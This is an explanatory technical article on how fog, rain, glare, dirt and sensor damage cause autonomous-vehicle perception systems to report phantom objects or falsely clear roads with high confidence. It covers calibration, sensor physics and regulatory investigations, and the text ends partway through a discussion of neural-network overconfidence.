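# Degraded sensor inputs and confident unsupported outputs in autonomous vehicle perception

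## What driving perception reports and when a report is unsupported

Perception is the part of a driving system that uses sensor data to determine which objects are near the vehicle, where they are and how they are moving. Cameras supply images, lidar measures distance with laser pulses, and radar measures distance and speed with radio waves. Neural networks interpret most of this data. In a conventional system the planner, the software that chooses the vehicle's path and speed, receives the networks' outputs but not the raw images. Fog, low sun, dirt, darkness or a faulty part can degrade the sensor data by removing or distorting information. The networks still produce an output for every frame. That output may include a car that does not exist or omit one that does, without any sign that the data has degraded.

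Who can notice such an error depends on the kind of system. SAE International, the engineering society that maintains the standard vocabulary, divides driving automation into six levels, 0 to 5. At Levels 0 to 2, called driver assistance, a human is driving and must supervise the features constantly and steer, brake or accelerate as safety requires (SAE Update, *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation*, 2022). At Levels 3 to 5, called automated driving, the system performs the complete driving task (SAE International, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*, 2021). A person in the driver's seat is then not driving (SAE, 2022), although at Level 3 that person must still take over on request.

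Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is an assistance system despite its name, while a robotaxi with an empty front seat is automated. Regulators also make this distinction. The first global regulations for automated driving, covered in UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), exclude assisted systems, as The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* notes. A driver using an assisted system can look through the windscreen and see a lorry that the camera missed, but a system with no human supervisor has to recognise for itself when its sensors can't see.

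### One camera frame

Consider a single frame from a car that is following another on a motorway. At a resolution of 1920 by 1080 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, the frame is a list of about 6.2 million numbers. The perception encoder, the first and usually largest part of the network, turns these into features: a coarser grid of numbers that respond to edges and textures and, deeper in the network, to patterns such as a wheel or a rear window. From the features the detector generates candidate boxes, regions that might contain an object. Its final layers give each candidate a class, adjust its edges and attach a confidence score between 0 and 1. Deshmukh, Hambarde and Proença (2026), in *Generalization Under Scrutiny*, write the result for an image $x$ as a set of triples:

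$$f(x)=\{(b_i,c_i,s_i)\}_{i=1}^{N(x)}$$

Here $b_i$ is a box, $c_i$ its class, $s_i$ its confidence score and $N(x)$ the number of detections.

Several candidate boxes usually cover the same car, so non-maximum suppression keeps the highest-scoring box and discards those that overlap it heavily. The system then keeps only detections with $s_i \geq \tau$, where $\tau$ is its operating threshold. With $\tau = 0.5$, it keeps a box scored 0.91 and discards one scored 0.32. Further software estimates distances, combines the detections with data from other sensors and earlier frames, and passes an object list to the planner. For this frame, the list might contain only a car 42 metres ahead in the same lane.

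The planner brakes or holds its speed based on that entry. It cannot go back to the pixels, and each earlier stage is similarly limited to the output of the one before it. Deshmukh and colleagues show that if the detector never generates a candidate where an object stands, no improvement to the later layers can recover the object.

Evaluators judge a detector by comparing its boxes with boxes that people have drawn. Intersection over union (IoU) is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, so identical boxes score 1 and separate boxes score 0. A detection usually counts as correct if its class is right and its IoU with a labelled object passes a set value, often 0.5. Precision is the share of detections that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. If a road scene holds 100 vehicles and the detector reports 80, of which 72 are correct,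 precision is 0.90 and recall is 0.72. Raising the operating threshold usually increases precision and reduces recall. Average precision is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall as the threshold varies. A vehicle runs at one threshold, however, and a good average precision does not show how many false objects the planner receives, or how many real ones are missing, at that threshold.

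### Outputs that the evidence does not support

Precision and recall compare an output with the truth, but they do not show whether the output was based on the image. An output is unsupported when the model's confidence in it is higher than the current sensor data warrants. A counterfactual test can help identify such outputs by checking whether the model would produce the same output with the same confidence if the relevant evidence were removed from the input. In the motorway frame, a tester could paint over the car ahead with plain road and run the detector again. If the score fell from 0.91 to 0.05, the detection depended on the car, but if it stayed near 0.9, the score must have come from something else. The test needs judgement, because a shadow or the glow of brake lights is also evidence of a car, and a badly edited image is an unusual input.

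A phantom detection is a reported object that is not there. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2026) describes an insect that landed on a rear camera. The software stitched the image into its all-round view, which then showed a giant fly that appeared to block the surroundings. The insect was real, but the data did not support an obstacle of that size at that place. Other phantoms are less connected to the scene. *VLADriveBench* (2026), a test of driving models that use language, filtered out a phantom car that one model, ORION, kept placing at the same coordinates.

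A real object reported in the wrong place can have the same effect. Land Line's *Paccar recall gives automatic emergency braking skeptics fresh ammo* describes a November 2026 recall of more than 6,000 trucks whose software could lose the radar's stored position and use a default too far to the left. A slow vehicle in the next lane could then appear to be in the truck's path and trigger the brakes.

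Unexplained braking alone is weaker evidence of a phantom. In the complaints that *Tesla Phantom Braking Investigation Closed by Feds* (2026) recounts, drivers said that their cars slowed by 10 to 20 miles per hour on highways with no vehicle in front. A phantom could cause this, but so could a planning error or a wrong speed limit. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), closed that case in June 2026. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) covers 695,000 vehicles and lists no crashes. But NHTSA also reviewed 347 reports of possible false activations in one group of heavy trucks with automatic emergency braking, and 24 of them involved a crash.

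A false clear is a confident judgement that the road is empty when an object is there, or when the sensors could not have shown one. It is harder to see in the output because an ordinary detector never states that the road is empty and simply lists no objects. Riedlinger, Maag and Gottschalk (2025), in *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space*, note that detectors score the boxes they report but make no probability assessment of the space outside them. An empty list therefore looks the same whether the camera has a clear view of an empty road or a lens covered in mud, and a planner that proceeds whenever no objects are listed will proceed in both cases.

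Riedlinger and colleagues propose a detector that does give a probability for empty space. Their network estimates $\Lambda(A)$, the expected number of objects in a region $A$ of the image. Under their statistical model, a Poisson process, the probability that the region contains none is

$$P(\text{no object in } A)=e^{-\Lambda(A)}$$

so an expected count of 0.05 gives a probability of about 0.95. They report that the method is well calibrated on image regions. It at least puts a number on a judgement that other detectors leave implicit, though the network learns $\Lambda$ from recorded images, and fog unlike anything in those images could still mislead it.

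Crashes under investigation in the United States fit the pattern of a false clear. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) concerns nine crashes of Tesla vehicles, one of them fatal, in conditions such as glare and airborne dust. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the system either did not detect that its cameras were impaired or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses revealed additional crashes in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Human drivers were responsible for supervising the system, but NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) raises the possibility that they did not know the system was impaired or that they had to intervene. In the same letter, NHTSA asks Tesla how the software recognises an obscured view, whether by confidence scores or by other means. The investigation has so far established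 that the system missed vehicles and warned drivers late, but not how confident the software was that the lane was free.

The remaining case is a correct guess based on what is usual. Detection depends on context, as Deshmukh and colleagues note, and the same car may be easier to recognise in a street than in an unfamiliar setting. Context is useful to human drivers too, but a detector can report an object from context alone. Suppose low sun turns the centre of the motorway frame white and the detector still reports a car ahead at 0.9 confidence, because nearly every similar frame in its training data had one. If a car happens to be there, the evaluator records a correct detection, even though the model would have given the same answer for an empty lane and might have missed a lorry parked across it. By contrast, a tracking system that detected the car clearly half a second ago has real evidence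 for it, though its confidence should fall as the last good view gets older.

### Why researchers say "hallucination"

Many researchers call such outputs hallucinations. In psychology, a hallucination is an experience as vivid as real perception but without an external stimulus. *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (2025) traces the word's use in computer vision back to image super-resolution, in which software sharpens a picture by inventing plausible fine detail. Such invention is intended in super-resolution but is usually a fault in perception. By 2022, researchers were using "object hallucination" to mean the prediction of non-existent or incorrect objects in detection and captioning, according to *Plausible May Not Be Faithful* (2022).

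Nascimento and colleagues adapt the psychological meaning of hallucination to driving, defining it as a perception failure that reaches the control software with the same force and clarity as a genuine perception, but without a corresponding stimulus. They acknowledge that the term has no universal definition, and their own usage goes beyond this definition, since their six types include missed vehicles and delayed data. A missed vehicle is a stimulus without a perception, the reverse of the psychological case. Grouping the two is still useful in practice because phantom vehicles and missed vehicles both raised the odds of a collision in the team's simulated intersection crossings.

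The choice of definition changes what a hallucination rate measures. *RoadscapesQA* (2026), a question-and-answer dataset of Indian roads, counts a hallucination when a model reports too many objects or wrongly answers yes, but not when it reports too few. A model could therefore miss every pedestrian in a counting task and still score well on this measure. *Feedback-Enhanced Hallucination-Resistant Vision-Language Model for Real-Time Scene Understanding* (2025) checks a written description against the detections that passed the threshold, so a description that repeats a phantom detection would pass. In medical imaging, too, *On hallucinations in AI-generated content for nuclear medicine imaging (the DREAM report)* (2025) finds published definitions inconsistent and sometimes contradictory. *Hallucinations in medical devices* (2025) aligns with a definition that requires an output to be both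 false and without evidence, which excludes guesses that happen to be correct. It also discusses "confabulation", a rival term for confident and misleading error.

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) attributes much of the confusion about the term to the fact that most definitions assume a source of truth without naming it. It proposes specifying the reference world, the inputs visible to the model and a rule for resolving conflicts between sources. The distinction between the world and the visible input matters in driving. If fog hides a pedestrian from the camera, a report of an empty road is false about the world but does not contradict the image. The report is still unsupported if the model makes it confidently, because an image of fog is not evidence that the road is empty.

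### Calibration

Whether a model is too confident is partly a question of counting. A model is well calibrated if its confidence scores match its observed success: in the example that Riedlinger and colleagues use, 70 of 100 predictions made with 70% confidence are correct. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE), which *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) sets out as follows. Divide $n$ outputs into $M$ groups, or bins, by confidence score, and let $B_m$ be the set of outputs in bin $m$. Then

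$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

where $\text{acc}(B_m)$ is the share of outputs in the bin that are correct, $\text{conf}(B_m)$ is their average confidence score and $|B_m|$ is their number. A perfectly calibrated model has an ECE of 0. For object detectors, precision can take the place of accuracy, as *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) explains: the evaluator asks what share of the detections in each bin match a real object.

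Suppose a detector produces 100 detections with scores of about 0.9 in clear weather, and 88 of them are correct. The gap between accuracy and score in that bin is |0.88 − 0.90| = 0.02, so the score is close to the actual probability that a detection is correct. In fog, the same detector produces another 100 detections with scores of about 0.9, but only 55 are correct, and the gap grows to |0.55 − 0.90| = 0.35. All 200 detections pass an operating threshold of 0.5, or even 0.8, so the planner receives all of them, including the 45 in fog whose reported object is absent, misplaced or of the wrong class. A score of 0.9 corresponds to lower accuracy in fog because of how detectors learn to assign scores.

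A single ECE can hide this. If a test set contains 9,500 such detections from clear weather and 500 from fog, 86% of them are correct overall and the gap is only about 0.04. Detectors also produce many boxes with scores near zero, which can lower the ECE. Adding 400 well-calibrated boxes of this kind to the 100 foggy detections reduces the ECE from 0.35 to 0.07, although the errors that affect the planner are unchanged. Calculating the ECE separately for each weather condition helps, as does dividing detections into finer groups. *Leveraging Multi-Rater Annotations to Calibrate Object Detectors in Microscopy Imaging* (2026) describes earlier work that grouped detections by box position and size as well as by score. On a road, that could separate small, distant vehicles from large, near ones.

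Calibration is also a property of a group of outputs, so it does not show whether any one of them is supported. On a road where a car is ahead in 90% of frames, a program that ignored the camera and always reported "car ahead, 0.9" would be perfectly calibrated, but every one of its outputs would fail the counterfactual test. Calibration omits missed objects, because an object that the detector never reported has no confidence score to put in a bin. If thick fog hides most of 100 vehicles and the detector reports 20 vehicles at 0.9 confidence, 18 of them correctly, the calibration gap is zero but recall is 0.18.

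## How cameras, lidar and radar lose information or record false signals

Weather, light, dirt and faults can remove evidence from sensor data, as when fog hides a car from a camera, or add false evidence, as when a lidar measures the distance to a snowflake. Removed evidence tends to cause missed objects and false clears, while false evidence tends to cause phantom detections.

Rain can make sensors lose information or record false signals. In 2018 and 2019, the US Department of Transportation tested five production cars with Level 2 driver assistance on a closed track in Ohio. According to the department's *Field Test of Automated Vehicles in Adverse Weather* (2022), some cars braked for falling rain as if it were an object, sometimes very harshly. Others lost track of the vehicle ahead and sped up. The cars usually corrected both errors shortly afterwards.

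A likelihood ratio expresses how strongly a measurement $E$ favours one explanation over another:

$$L=\frac{P(E\mid\text{car ahead})}{P(E\mid\text{empty lane})}$$

The strength of a sensor reading as evidence of a car depends on a ratio: the probability of that reading when a car is there, divided by its probability when the lane is empty. A ratio far above 1 favours a car, a ratio near 0 favours an empty lane, and a ratio of 1 favours neither. Suppose a lidar receives no echoes from above the road surface in the lane ahead. In clear air this might happen 1% of the time when a car is there and 99% of the time when the lane is empty, a ratio of about 0.01. If a car is ahead in 10% of frames, the absence of echoes lowers the probability of a car from 10% to about 0.1%. In thick fog the lidar might receive no echoes 90% of the time even with a car in the lane. If the figure for an empty lane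 is still 99%, the ratio is about 0.91, and the absence of echoes lowers the probability of a car only to about 9%.

The lidar data is the same in both cases, but it is good evidence of an empty lane only in clear air. Software that applied the clear-air ratio in fog would wrongly report the lane as clear. False signals make the ratio favour the wrong conclusion. Spray behind a lorry, for example, can return a cluster of points much like those from a solid object. Software can try to filter out such points, but it cannot recover echoes that never reached the sensor.

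### Cameras

In *RGB Cameras Failures and Their Effects in Autonomous Driving Applications* (2023), Ceccarelli and Secci describe a camera's image sensor as a grid of millions of photosites. Each photosite produces an electrical charge in proportion to the number of photons that hit it, and a converter turns the charge into a number. Anything that changes how many photons arrive, or where they land, changes the image.

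Fog does this in two ways. Its droplets scatter some of an object's light away from the camera, and they also scatter daylight into the camera from all along the line of sight. The usual model, Koschmieder's law, adds the two effects:

$$I(x)=J(x)\,t(x)+A\,(1-t(x)),\qquad t(x)=e^{-\beta d(x)}$$

Here $I(x)$ is the brightness recorded at pixel $x$, $J(x)$ is the brightness it would have in clear air, and $A$ is the brightness of the fog itself. The transmission $t(x)$ is the share of the object's light that reaches the camera. It falls as the distance $d(x)$ or the fog density $\beta$ increases. *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026) defines visibility as the distance at which transmission has fallen to 5%, or about $3/\beta$. *FogDrive* (Panwar, Varshney and Patil, 2026), a simulated driving dataset, uses densities of 0.018, 0.03 and 0.06 per metre for visibilities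 of roughly 165, 100 and 50 metres.

With 100 metres of visibility and an object 50 metres away, $t=e^{-0.03\times 50}\approx 0.22$. Two points at the same distance receive the same added light from the fog, so that term cancels when one brightness is subtracted from the other:

$$I_1-I_2=t\,(J_1-J_2)$$

The object therefore keeps about 22% of its contrast. Suppose a dark car has a brightness of 0.2, the road 0.5 and the fog 0.8, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The camera then records the car at about 0.67 and the road at about 0.73, so the difference between them shrinks from 0.30 to 0.07. The car 42 metres ahead in the earlier motorway frame would keep 28% of its contrast in this fog and only 8% in the densest FogDrive setting.

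If software had exact values for $A$ and $t$, it could reverse the equation to recover the clear image, $J=A+(I-A)/t$. But dividing by $t$ also multiplies any noise in the image, by about 4.5 at 50 metres and by 20 at the limit of visibility. The restored image can look sharp and still lack the detail that the noise covered.

*Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data* (2017), which used the model to add fog to clear images, cautions that a single value for $A$ is generally valid only in daytime. At night, headlights and street lamps illuminate the fog unevenly. According to *Estimating Fog Parameters from a Sequence of Stereo Images* (2025), the model also does not hold for rain and snow, because their particles vary too much from place to place and moment to moment.

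Cameras lose information in low light because photons arrive at random. A photosite that receives $N$ photons on average typically varies by about $\sqrt{N}$ from one exposure to the next, so the signal-to-noise ratio is also about $\sqrt{N}$. If a pedestrian's coat reflects 10% less light than the wall behind it, one photosite might collect 10,000 photons from the wall by day and another might collect 9,000 from the coat. The difference of 1,000 is about seven times the combined noise of 138. With a hundredth of the light, the counts are 100 and 90, and the difference of 10 is smaller than the noise of about 14. Amplifying the signal brightens the picture but amplifies the noise equally. Averaging over many pixels reduces the noise but loses fine detail.

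A longer exposure collects more photons but causes motion blur. Suppose a pedestrian 20 metres away moves sideways relative to the camera at 15 metres per second, as can happen when the car turns. An exposure of 20 milliseconds then spreads each point over 0.3 metres. In an image 1,920 pixels wide that covers 100 degrees, the smear is about 12 pixels long and the pedestrian is about 20 pixels wide.

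Low sun can expose a camera to too much light. Each photosite on the sensor can hold a limited charge, and once full it outputs the maximum value no matter how much more light arrives. If a white lorry and the bright sky behind it both reach the maximum, the boundary between them is lost. A shorter exposure can preserve detail in the bright area but leaves the shadows darker and noisier. Light reflecting between the surfaces of the lens can also form bright patches, called flare, that do not correspond to anything on the road.

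Dirt on a camera lens blocks light from part of the scene and usually appears as a soft smudge because it is too close to be in focus. A water drop bends the light and can shift or distort whatever lies behind it. Ceccarelli and Secci list 26 camera failures, including ice, condensation, a broken lens, dead pixels and a faulty shutter that makes the image too bright or too dark. In all but two, the camera can keep delivering an altered image, which is harder to notice than a missing one. A failed photosite can also alter the pixels around it, because each photosite measures only red, green or blue and the camera estimates the other two colours from neighbouring photosites. Ceccarelli and Secci could not rate the risk of individual failures because they lacked reference data.

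A misaligned camera can produce a sharp image that still leads to errors in locating objects. Many single-camera systems estimate an object's distance from how far below the horizon it meets the road. For a camera 1.4 metres above the ground, the tyres of a car 42 metres ahead meet the road 1.9 degrees below the horizon. If the camera tilts by one degree and the software does not correct for it, the calculated distance becomes about 88 or 28 metres, depending on the direction of the tilt.

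Stowe, Alcazar and colleagues at the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute tested a misaligned camera for *Safety Implications of Potential Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Sensor Degradation* (2025). They moved the camera from one sedan to another of similar size, which changed its tilt by a few degrees and its height by a few centimetres. The camera then detected a parked car later and misplaced it by a few metres, with the largest errors at long range. One industry expert the team interviewed said that some production sensors continuously correct small misalignments.

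### Lidar

A lidar measures distance by timing the echoes of its laser pulses. An echo that arrives after 0.28 microseconds comes from an object 42 metres away. Because the light crosses the fog twice, fog multiplies the received power by $e^{-2\alpha R}$, where $R$ is the distance and $\alpha$ corresponds to $\beta$ for a camera. At 50 metres, in fog with 100 metres of visibility, the echo has about 5% of its clear-air power. If the echo is too weak for the receiver to detect, the lidar records no point.

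The droplets also send light back. The simulation that Panwar and colleagues use compares the echo from the fog with the weakened echo from the object. If the fog's echo is stronger, the point on the object disappears and a false point appears closer to the sensor. *A New Adversarial Perspective for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection* (2024) reports measurements with real mist, in which sprayed water reduced the number of points from the front of a car from 757 to between 282 and 325, a loss of 57 to 63%.

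The main effect of rain on lidar depends on distance. Researchers at the University of Warwick simulated a lidar in rain and found that, within 50 metres of the vehicle, it registered several raindrops as objects. Between 50 and 100 metres, it made fewer such errors, but real objects became harder to detect as rain intensity and distance increased.

In *Beyond the Snowflakes*, Yang and Bos (2026) used filters to estimate that falling snow produced an average of 9% of the lidar points in a scan, and at most 28%, in recordings from Michigan's Upper Peninsula. Five detectors trained on clear-weather data had higher average precision when snowfall was heavier. Removing the snow points raised average precision by a mean of 6.7%, which shows that the falling snow did impair detection, but average precision still rose with heavier snowfall even after filtering. In a second dataset, from Canada,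 filtering made almost no difference, and detection again improved with heavier snow.

Yang and Bos's explanation is that cars in the heavy-snow frames returned more points. They suggest that snow lying on a car enlarges its surface and scatters laser light in all directions, whereas smooth paint reflects much of it away from the sensor. They have not yet tested this physically. Their statistical analysis of the Michigan data supports the broader explanation that point counts matter, since the number of points on a car and its distance predicted detection far better than the amount of falling snow did. Sorting a dataset only by how heavily snow was falling could therefore make a detector look robust when the cars were just easier to find.

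### Radar

Fog hardly affects radar because its droplets are far smaller than the radar's wavelength. Automotive radar at 77 gigahertz has a wavelength of about 4 millimetres, while Panwar and colleagues put fog droplets at roughly 1 to 40 micrometres. Raindrops are much closer in size to the wavelength and do weaken the signal.

Material on or near the sensor is often a bigger problem. Many radars sit behind a plastic bumper, where dirt, ice or repair filler can collect out of the driver's sight. Water absorbs radio waves, and metal can reflect them or turn their energy into heat. None of the cars in the USDOT tests had difficulty in light falling snow. But a modest amount of slush on part of a heated radar could affect adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the vehicle ahead. When the testers put ice on the sensors, none of the cars worked properly.

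Radar records false objects mainly through reflections. Imagine a car 40 metres ahead, with a metal barrier running parallel to both vehicles 5 metres to one side. The direct path to the car is 40 metres, and the path that bounces off the barrier is 41.2 metres. Radar calculates distance as half the total journey and direction from where the wave arrives, and three further echoes are possible:

| Outward path | Return path | Where the radar places the object |
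|---|---|---|
| via the barrier | direct | 40.6 m away, in the direction of the car |
| direct | via the barrier | 40.6 m away, in the direction of the barrier |
| via the barrier | via the barrier | 41.2 m away, at the car's mirror image behind the barrier |

*RISE* (2025), a paper on indoor radar, uses the same differences in distance and direction to identify these ghosts. On roads, a ghost can persist for many frames and move at a believable speed because it is the reflection of a real vehicle. Ghosts can also outnumber real targets, as in one test scenario in *Target Induced Angle Grid Regularized Estimation for Ghost Identification in Automotive Radar* (2026), which has three real targets with two ghosts each.

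A radar ghost behind a barrier or wall is the easiest kind to recognise, since no car could be there. *Ghost Points Matter* (2025) uses such points to locate real vehicles. In a tunnel whose shape is known, its method traces a point that appears outside the road back along the reflected path to the vehicle's real position. Without a model of the walls, the software has only the false position.

### Measured losses in rain

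Cameras, lidars and radars must be tested in the same rain to be compared. For *Investigation of ADAS/ADS Sensor and System Response to Rainfall Rate* (2024), Cowan and Stowe produced rain with equipment along a 200-metre test road at Virginia Tech. They tested all three types of sensor at average rates of 21 and 40 millimetres per hour, using a vehicle and a dummy of a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian, as targets.

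The lidars lost about 1% of their detection range for each millimetre of rain per hour, or about 40% in the heavier rain. In that rain, the radars lost about 20% of their range for detecting the vehicle and more for the dummy, probably because the dummy reflects a weaker signal. The long-range and short-range cameras lost at least 60%. A third camera, with built-in software that detected only the vehicle target, lost 20%. Cowan and Stowe suggest that its detection model, designed for driver assistance, may explain the better result. The camera figures therefore depend on software as well as optics, and the 60% loss does not measure how much visual information rain removes.

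A 40% loss would reduce a 100-metre detection range to 60 metres. A car travelling at 90 kilometres per hour (25 metres per second) covers the lost 40 metres in 1.6 seconds.

### Worn, dirty and badly repaired sensors

The study by Stowe and colleagues, which NHTSA published in December 2025, covers damage that accumulates over a car's life. It excludes rain and lighting because they are temporary. The team reviewed earlier research, interviewed manufacturers and suppliers, and collected damaged parts. They then made removable panels that reproduced the damage and tested them with stationary targets to find which types of damage had the largest and most distinct effects.

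The team selected five optical degradations for the cameras and lidars: sandblasting to imitate pitting and scratches, clear silicone sealant to imitate tree sap, coloured tint to imitate discoloration, shellac, and a film of vapour from plastic. The radar panels carried epoxy, steel-reinforced epoxy, blacktop sealant, spruce needles, or body filler with metal mesh to imitate a poor bumper repair. Each degradation had low, medium and high severity levels, which were 1, 5 and 10 passes for sandblasting and 3, 6 and 12 coats for shellac. The levels describe how the team made the panels, so "medium" shellac and "medium" epoxy may not be equally harmful.

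In the component tests, a car carrying four lidars, four radars and two cameras drove towards and away from an identical car, and also weaved as it approached while the other car was parked. Satellite positioning accurate to about 10 centimetres recorded where both cars were. At about 13 metres, the lidars returned the following from the target car:

| Lidar | Degradation | Points | Average intensity |
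|---|---|---:|---:|
| 128-beam | None | 2,050 | 24.1 |
| 128-beam | Sandblasting, high | 62 | 4.9 |
| Solid-state | None | 495 | 29.6 |
| Solid-state | Sealant, low | 428 | 29.0 |
| Solid-state | Sealant, medium | 454 | 24.9 |
| Solid-state | Sealant, high | 303 | 27.2 |

Heavy sandblasting removed 97% of the 128-beam lidar's points. The smaller differences are less certain because the clean solid-state lidar returned 495 points in one comparison and 666 in another at the same distance. That gap is larger than the one between clean and lightly sealed panels. Low-level tint had a larger effect than this variation, cutting the solid-state count from 495 to 172.

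The radar results did not always worsen with severity. At distances up to 45 metres, filler with mesh, epoxy and steel-reinforced epoxy significantly reduced the number of returns to the short-range 77-gigahertz radar and to the near scan of the long-range one. Yet a short-range 24-gigahertz radar tracked the target more often with the high level of filler and mesh than with the low or medium level. Stowe and colleagues suggest that the thickest layer may have blocked weak, distracting echoes and left only the strongest, most of which came from the car. The average strength of the remaining echoes also sometimes rose when a panel was added, possibly for the same reason, so a strong average signal does not prove that a radar is unobstructed.

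The team analysed only one of the two cameras. Most degradations did not change that camera's maximum detection distance, but shellac at any level prevented it from detecting the target in three of the four manoeuvres. Although the sealant looked clear, it had more effect than the team expected because its uneven surface acted as a lens.

These measurements probably understate the difficulty of real driving. The track was uncluttered, and for the lidars and two of the radars the team kept only the points inside a box around the target's known position, which a vehicle in traffic would not know in advance. The box also excluded false points elsewhere in the scene, so the tests provide much more information about lost points than about false ones. The team had already dropped its pedestrian target because the lidar echo from the pedestrian's clothing was too weak, so the published losses apply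 to cars.

Stowe and colleagues ran whole-vehicle tests with the panels attached to three production cars that combined a forward radar with a camera. They tested lane detection on two of the cars at 35 miles per hour. Tint, sealant and shellac impaired it most on the first car, and shellac and heavy sandblasting did so on the second. They ran each condition only once, and the first car missed the dashed left-hand line about 60% of the time even with a clean camera. On the second car, the high level of shellac caused fewer errors than the low and medium levels, perhaps because it had fewer air bubbles.

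The team then drove each car at 25 miles per hour towards a stationary soft dummy car, with the radar covered and the camera clean. Two cars warned the driver and braked in all 15 degraded conditions. The third did both in 8 of 14 conditions and neither in the other 6: medium and high levels of blacktop, low and medium levels of steel-reinforced epoxy, and high levels of spruce needles and of filler with mesh. Adaptive cruise control engaged on all three cars in every test, possibly because it has more time to detect and follow a moving vehicle and can also use the camera.

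The researchers covered the third car's radar with the thickest steel-reinforced epoxy and repeated the approach to test whether the car could diagnose the fault. The car took about three runs, or some 15 minutes, to report that its radar functions were unavailable.

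## How a detector gives a high score to weak evidence

A detector runs the same calculation on a foggy image as on a clear one. Its confidence score can stay high even when fog, darkness or dirt has weakened the evidence, because the detector learned to assign scores under the conditions in its training data.

### From features to a score

For each candidate box, the last layer of the network multiplies every feature by a learned weight and adds up the results, plus a constant known as the bias. The total, $z$, can be any number. Many detectors use the sigmoid function to convert it into a score between 0 and 1:

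$$s=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A total of 0 gives a score of 0.5, and a total of 2.35 gives 0.91. Other detectors use softmax, which takes one total for each class and one for "background" and converts them into shares that add up to 1:

$$s_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If the totals for pedestrian, car and background are 4, 1 and 2, softmax gives them shares of 0.84, 0.04 and 0.11. Neither function has an output for an image that is too poor to judge. When a softmax detector's pedestrian share falls, the difference must go to another class or to background, and background means nothing is there.

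Training sets the weights by penalising wrong scores. A common penalty is $-\log s$ when the box contains a pedestrian and $-\log(1-s)$ when it does not. Suppose that a share $q$ of the training views with the same features contain a pedestrian. If the network gives all of them the score $s$, the average penalty is

$$-q\log s-(1-q)\log(1-s)$$

which is lowest at $s=q$. A well-trained score therefore approximates the share of similar training views in which the object was present. Real detectors only come close to this, since many use modified penalties and all of them discard boxes after scoring. But the score describes the training data in any case, and the formula contains nothing about the state of the camera today.

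### A pedestrian in fog

Take a detector with a single pedestrian feature that is either on or off, and suppose that 5% of views contain a pedestrian. In clear weather the feature fires in 90% of the views with a pedestrian and 0.45% of those without. In fog, pedestrians lose their outlines and so do lamp posts and signs, and the feature fires in 60% of the views with a pedestrian and 20% of those without. For 10,000 views in each condition:

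| | Clear | Fog |
|---|---:|---:|
| Feature fires, pedestrian present (of 500) | 450 | 300 |
| Feature fires, no pedestrian (of 9,500) | 43 | 1,900 |
| Share of firings with a pedestrian | 0.91 | 0.14 |
| Score from the network trained in clear weather | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The likelihood ratio from the previous section shows where the error enters. With $\pi$ as the share of views that contain a pedestrian, the correct total is

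$$z=\ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}+\ln L$$

In clear weather $L=0.90/0.0045=200$, so $z=-2.94+5.30\approx2.35$ and the score is 0.91. In fog $L$ is only 3, so the correct $z$ is $-2.94+1.10\approx-1.85$ and the score should be 0.14. The network still produces 2.35 in fog whenever the feature fires, because its learned weights are fixed and it does not calculate $L$ for the current weather.

The low score is also wrong in fog. When the feature stays off, the clear-weather network gives a score of about 0.005, but a pedestrian is present in 2.6% of such views in fog, about five times the rate the score implies. With an operating threshold of 0.5, the detector would report all 1,900 phantoms in fog and miss 200 real pedestrians, compared with 50 missed in clear weather.

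The score can also be wrong when the image is perfect. If only 1% of views contain a pedestrian, as might happen on a rural road at night, a firing with $L=200$ should score 0.67 instead of 0.91. Deshmukh and colleagues treat this change in class frequency and a change in the images as separate causes of failure, although the two often occur together.

If a different kind of fog reduced the firing rates to 30% and 0.15%, the ratio would still be 200 and the score of 0.91 would still be correct, but the detector would miss 350 of the 500 pedestrians. Real features also vary in strength, so fog may weaken a feature without switching it off, which would lower the score. Two theoretical accounts differ on whether scores rise or fall when the input no longer resembles the training data.

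### Certainty far from the training data

The first account predicts rising confidence. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) studies networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every class total is a linear function of the pixel values.

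Now multiply all the values in an image $x$ by a growing factor $\alpha$. The input eventually enters a region that it never leaves, and from there the differences between the class totals grow in proportion to $\alpha$. If the gap between two classes is $0.5\alpha$, the softmax share of the leading class is 0.73 at $\alpha=2$ and 0.993 at $\alpha=10$. The theorem covers almost every starting image, provided that no two classes have identical weights in the final region. For any small $\epsilon$, there is a factor $\alpha$ and a class $k$ such that

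$$s_k(\alpha x)\geq 1-\epsilon$$

Confidence approaches 1 even though the input has become meaningless. This does not happen with every kind of classifier. Hein and colleagues also prove that a network that scores an input by its closeness to stored examples gives all classes nearly equal confidence when the input is far from all of those examples.

However, camera pixel values stay between 0 and a maximum, so the theorem does not directly apply to images, as the paper acknowledges. As a test, the team scaled up random noise until each classifier's confidence reached 99.9%, then clipped the result to the permitted range. They also measured average confidence on smoothed noise that had never left that range.

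| Trained on | Mean confidence, real test images | Mean confidence, smoothed noise | Multiplied and clipped noise scored above 0.95 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.991 | 0.463 | 98.7% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.980 | 0.720 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 0.949 | 0.825 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-100 (objects) | 0.751 | 0.614 | 99.8% |

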